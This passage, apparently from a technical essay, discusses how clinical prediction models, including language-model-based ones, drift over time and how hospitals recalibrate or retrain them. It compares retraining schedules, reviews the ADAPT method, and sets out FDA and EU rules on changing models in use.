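After quarterly intercept updates, the jointly fitted intercept was still −0.47. With a slope of 0.76 and a death rate of 13%, a model whose average prediction is correct should have a joint intercept of about −0.46, so the fitted value does not indicate overestimation.

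The simulation was also more favourable than real use. It updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, although it takes a year to learn who survived. In practice, each update would have relied on patients from at least four quarters before. *Implementation of a dynamic model* (Tanner, 2024) describes updates to a model of five-year survival with cystic fibrosis, where the delay is longer. The first model used patients' condition in 2005 and follow-up to 2010, so the data on their condition were already five years old when the model was ready.

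### A children's emergency department

The most detailed comparison of retraining schedules comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a child arriving at the emergency department would be admitted. Their model combined coded facts, such as the triage category, with embeddings that BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text, produced from the triage nurse's notes. The records covered 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024, about a fifth of which led to admission.

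The team simulated five years of use under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. They added up each day's predicted probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, and compared the forecast with the number of admissions.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average error, beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84.3% | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 84.4% | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 84.2% | 3.69 |
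| Every six months | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 83.7% | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 83.1% | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 84.3% | 5.86 |
| Never | 82.2% | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same average AUROC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that checked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have thought the two schedules equally good. Longer gaps between updates did not always give worse results, which suggests that the timing of an update relative to a sudden change also matters.

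The model that was never retrained had an expected calibration error of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for the model retrained weekly. Its calibration intercept was 0.321, compared with 0.034. If its slope was close to 1, the actual odds of admission were about 1.4 times the odds it predicted. By 2024 its predictions were off by 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital with about 38 admissions a day, and its AUROC had fallen from 85.2% to 79.9%. The drift became pronounced from early 2022, when Western Australia had its largest wave of Covid-19 cases.

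The bed errors are smaller than one would expect by chance. With 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, even a perfectly calibrated model should miss by about 3.7 beds a day on average if the children's admissions are independent. The reported error may be only 2.57 beds because the team averaged each week's errors before taking absolute values, or because doctors admit fewer borderline cases when the wards are full. The comparison between schedules still holds if the team calculated all the errors in the same way.

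The training method could have distorted the probabilities too. The team used synthetic oversampling, which creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome, in this case admissions. If this raised the share of admissions in the training data from 20% to 50%, the predicted odds would be four times too high, and a child with a true risk of 0.20 would get a score of 0.50. The weekly model's intercept was close to zero, so a later stage probably undid most of the distortion. Oversampling can't explain the unretrained model's error, which was in the opposite direction.

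Williams and colleagues conclude that a hospital should retrain at least monthly. The study supports retraining over doing nothing, but it had no arm that only recalibrated the old model. Updating the intercept each month might have removed much of the bed error, though it would not have recovered the lost AUROC. Monthly retraining also suits admission better than most outcomes, because the hospital knows within hours whether a child has been admitted. For readmission within 30 days, the newest usable outcomes are always a month old.

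### How much history to train on

A team that retrains a model has to decide which years of data to include. Zhou and colleagues compared training on the whole history with training on the latest four periods, using six sources of medical data. To separate the effect of the data's age from that of its amount, they also trained on random samples of the whole history, matched in size to the recent window. In their results, which cover ranking but not calibration, the full history was better for many of the datasets, while a recent window could be better for others.

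The transplant results suggest that the benefit of older data depends on how the model is updated. Adding seven older quarters greatly improved the refitted model but made little difference to the intercept update. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a related problem from simulations, in which there were often too few new patients to fit a new model. It suggests combining old and new data but notes that the proportions are a subjective choice that can affect the model.

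*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a New York study, estimated the smallest sample its models needed and so used a window of 2,000 Covid-19 patients. A short window makes sense in a pandemic, when treatment changes within months. A hospital with slower drift could use a longer one.

Retraining on newer data does not always improve a model. Ma and colleagues also trained new models on the 2017, 2019 and 2021 surveys and tested each on the next survey. The 2017 model did better than the original 2015 model on the 2019 survey, with an intercept of 0.044 instead of −0.115. But the 2019 model did worse than the original on the 2021 survey (0.134 instead of 0.030), and the 2021 model did about as well as the original on the 2023 survey. If an outcome becomes more common and then less common again, a model trained at the peak can be worse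 calibrated than an older one.

Old records can offer some protection when a model influences its own future training data. The review by Guo and colleagues describes a simulation in which a model's false alarms led to wrong labels in later records. Refitting on all available data limited the damage better than refitting on recent data alone, because the older records predated the model.

### Training for drift that hasn't happened yet

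The repairs above correct a model for the present. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to make one that will last longer without new outcomes. Their method, ADAPT, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past period and to the current one.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these regressions, and keep those that still predict reasonably well for current patients whom the team held back. These mixtures stand for plausible futures.
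3. Choose the coefficients that do best in the worst of these futures.

In symbols, ADAPT looks for

min over β of max over b in C of loss(β; b)

where β is the model's set of coefficients and C is the set of plausible futures. Suppose the phrase "lives alone" had a coefficient of 0.9 ten years ago and has one of 0.3 today. An equal mixture gives 0.6. If a model with 0.6 predicts almost as well for current patients, ADAPT treats a return to 0.6 as possible and guards against it. A tuning number sets how much worse a mixture may be and still count. A larger set gives more protection but sacrifices accuracy today.

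Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on simulated data with 100 predictors and 15 periods, with a sudden change in the eighth. They also tested its predictions of suicide attempts within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, and Duke University's health system. These records cover the pandemic and the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. Xiong and colleagues report that ADAPT was more stable over time than the alternatives.

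The simulations were scored by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. Calibration is worth checking from the start because training for the worst case, unlike ordinary logistic regression with an intercept, does not ensure that the average prediction equals the outcome rate in the training data. A hospital could update the intercept, but it would need recent outcomes again as soon as the rate changed.

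ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. A new drug, or a template unlike any earlier one, may not fit any such mixture. But the method has an advantage for private records because it needs only the coefficients from earlier periods, not the patients' data. A hospital that has to delete old notes could keep the coefficients. For use with a language model, Xiong and colleagues suggest treating the last layer or layers of a pretrained network as the predictors. The rest of the network would then have to stay fixed, because the old coefficients are meaningless if the numbers they multiply have changed.

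### Repairs for language models

The best evidence on repairing drift comes from models much smaller and simpler than domain language models. The findings on recalibration should carry over, because recalibration uses only a model's scores and the observed outcomes. An intercept update works the same way for Lang1 as for a logistic regression. The findings on retraining carry over less well. Refitting 15 parameters can go badly wrong when the data include only 60 deaths, so fine-tuning a whole network on as few would be risky, even though pretraining gives it a better starting point.

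The Perth model is only a partial test, because the notes were one of several inputs and the results don't show how much of the drift came from the text. A full retraining cycle also took only about five minutes on four high-end processors, whereas few hospitals could repeat Lang1's month-long pretraining on such a schedule.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with cross-entropy led to better calibration than training for reward. In the StockTwits experiments, which measured only F1, updating the previous month's model worked better than starting a new one.

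Fine-tuning on new notes can also cause forgetting, in which a network gets worse at cases that the new notes don't include. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes its model on one winter's notes, when most patients with a fever had influenza and recovered quickly. The model learns to assign a lower risk to notes that mention a fever. If there were hardly any transplant patients that winter, the training wouldn't prevent their risk scores from falling too, although a fever is far more dangerous for them. The overall calibration curve would barely show the error.

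Mixing older labelled notes into the new ones reduces forgetting but can shift the model's predictions back toward old outcome rates, as in the earlier example of a corpus with two sets of diagnosis codes. Updating the intercept using recent patients would correct this.

The hospital should therefore keep some recent discharge records out of the fine-tuning, and use one part of them to recalibrate the new model and the other to check the result. It should also run the old and new models on a fixed set of older notes, including rare conditions, to look for forgetting.

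Any earlier correction must be removed when a new model replaces the old one. Suppose the hospital had been multiplying the old model's odds by 1.43 because readmissions had become more common. The new model has already learned the higher rate from recent notes. If the software still applies the old correction, it raises a correct prediction of 0.15 to 0.20.

### Rules on changing a model in use

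Regulators treat some clinical models as medical devices, so recalibrating or retraining one can change a device they have already approved. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An intercept update within stated limits would fit such a plan well, because the manufacturer can specify the method and the test in advance. The effects of new fine-tuning are harder to predict.

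The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data while a system is in use. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them too. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as one. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

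The rules are less clear for models that a hospital builds for itself. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that they can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. This is difficult when a network has computed a score from a long note. EU medical device law lets a hospital make and use its own device without the usual certification if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and the hospital doesn't pass the device to another organisation. Because such a device needs no outside assessment, it probably also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices. The hospital still has to review how the device performs in clinical use and correct any problems.
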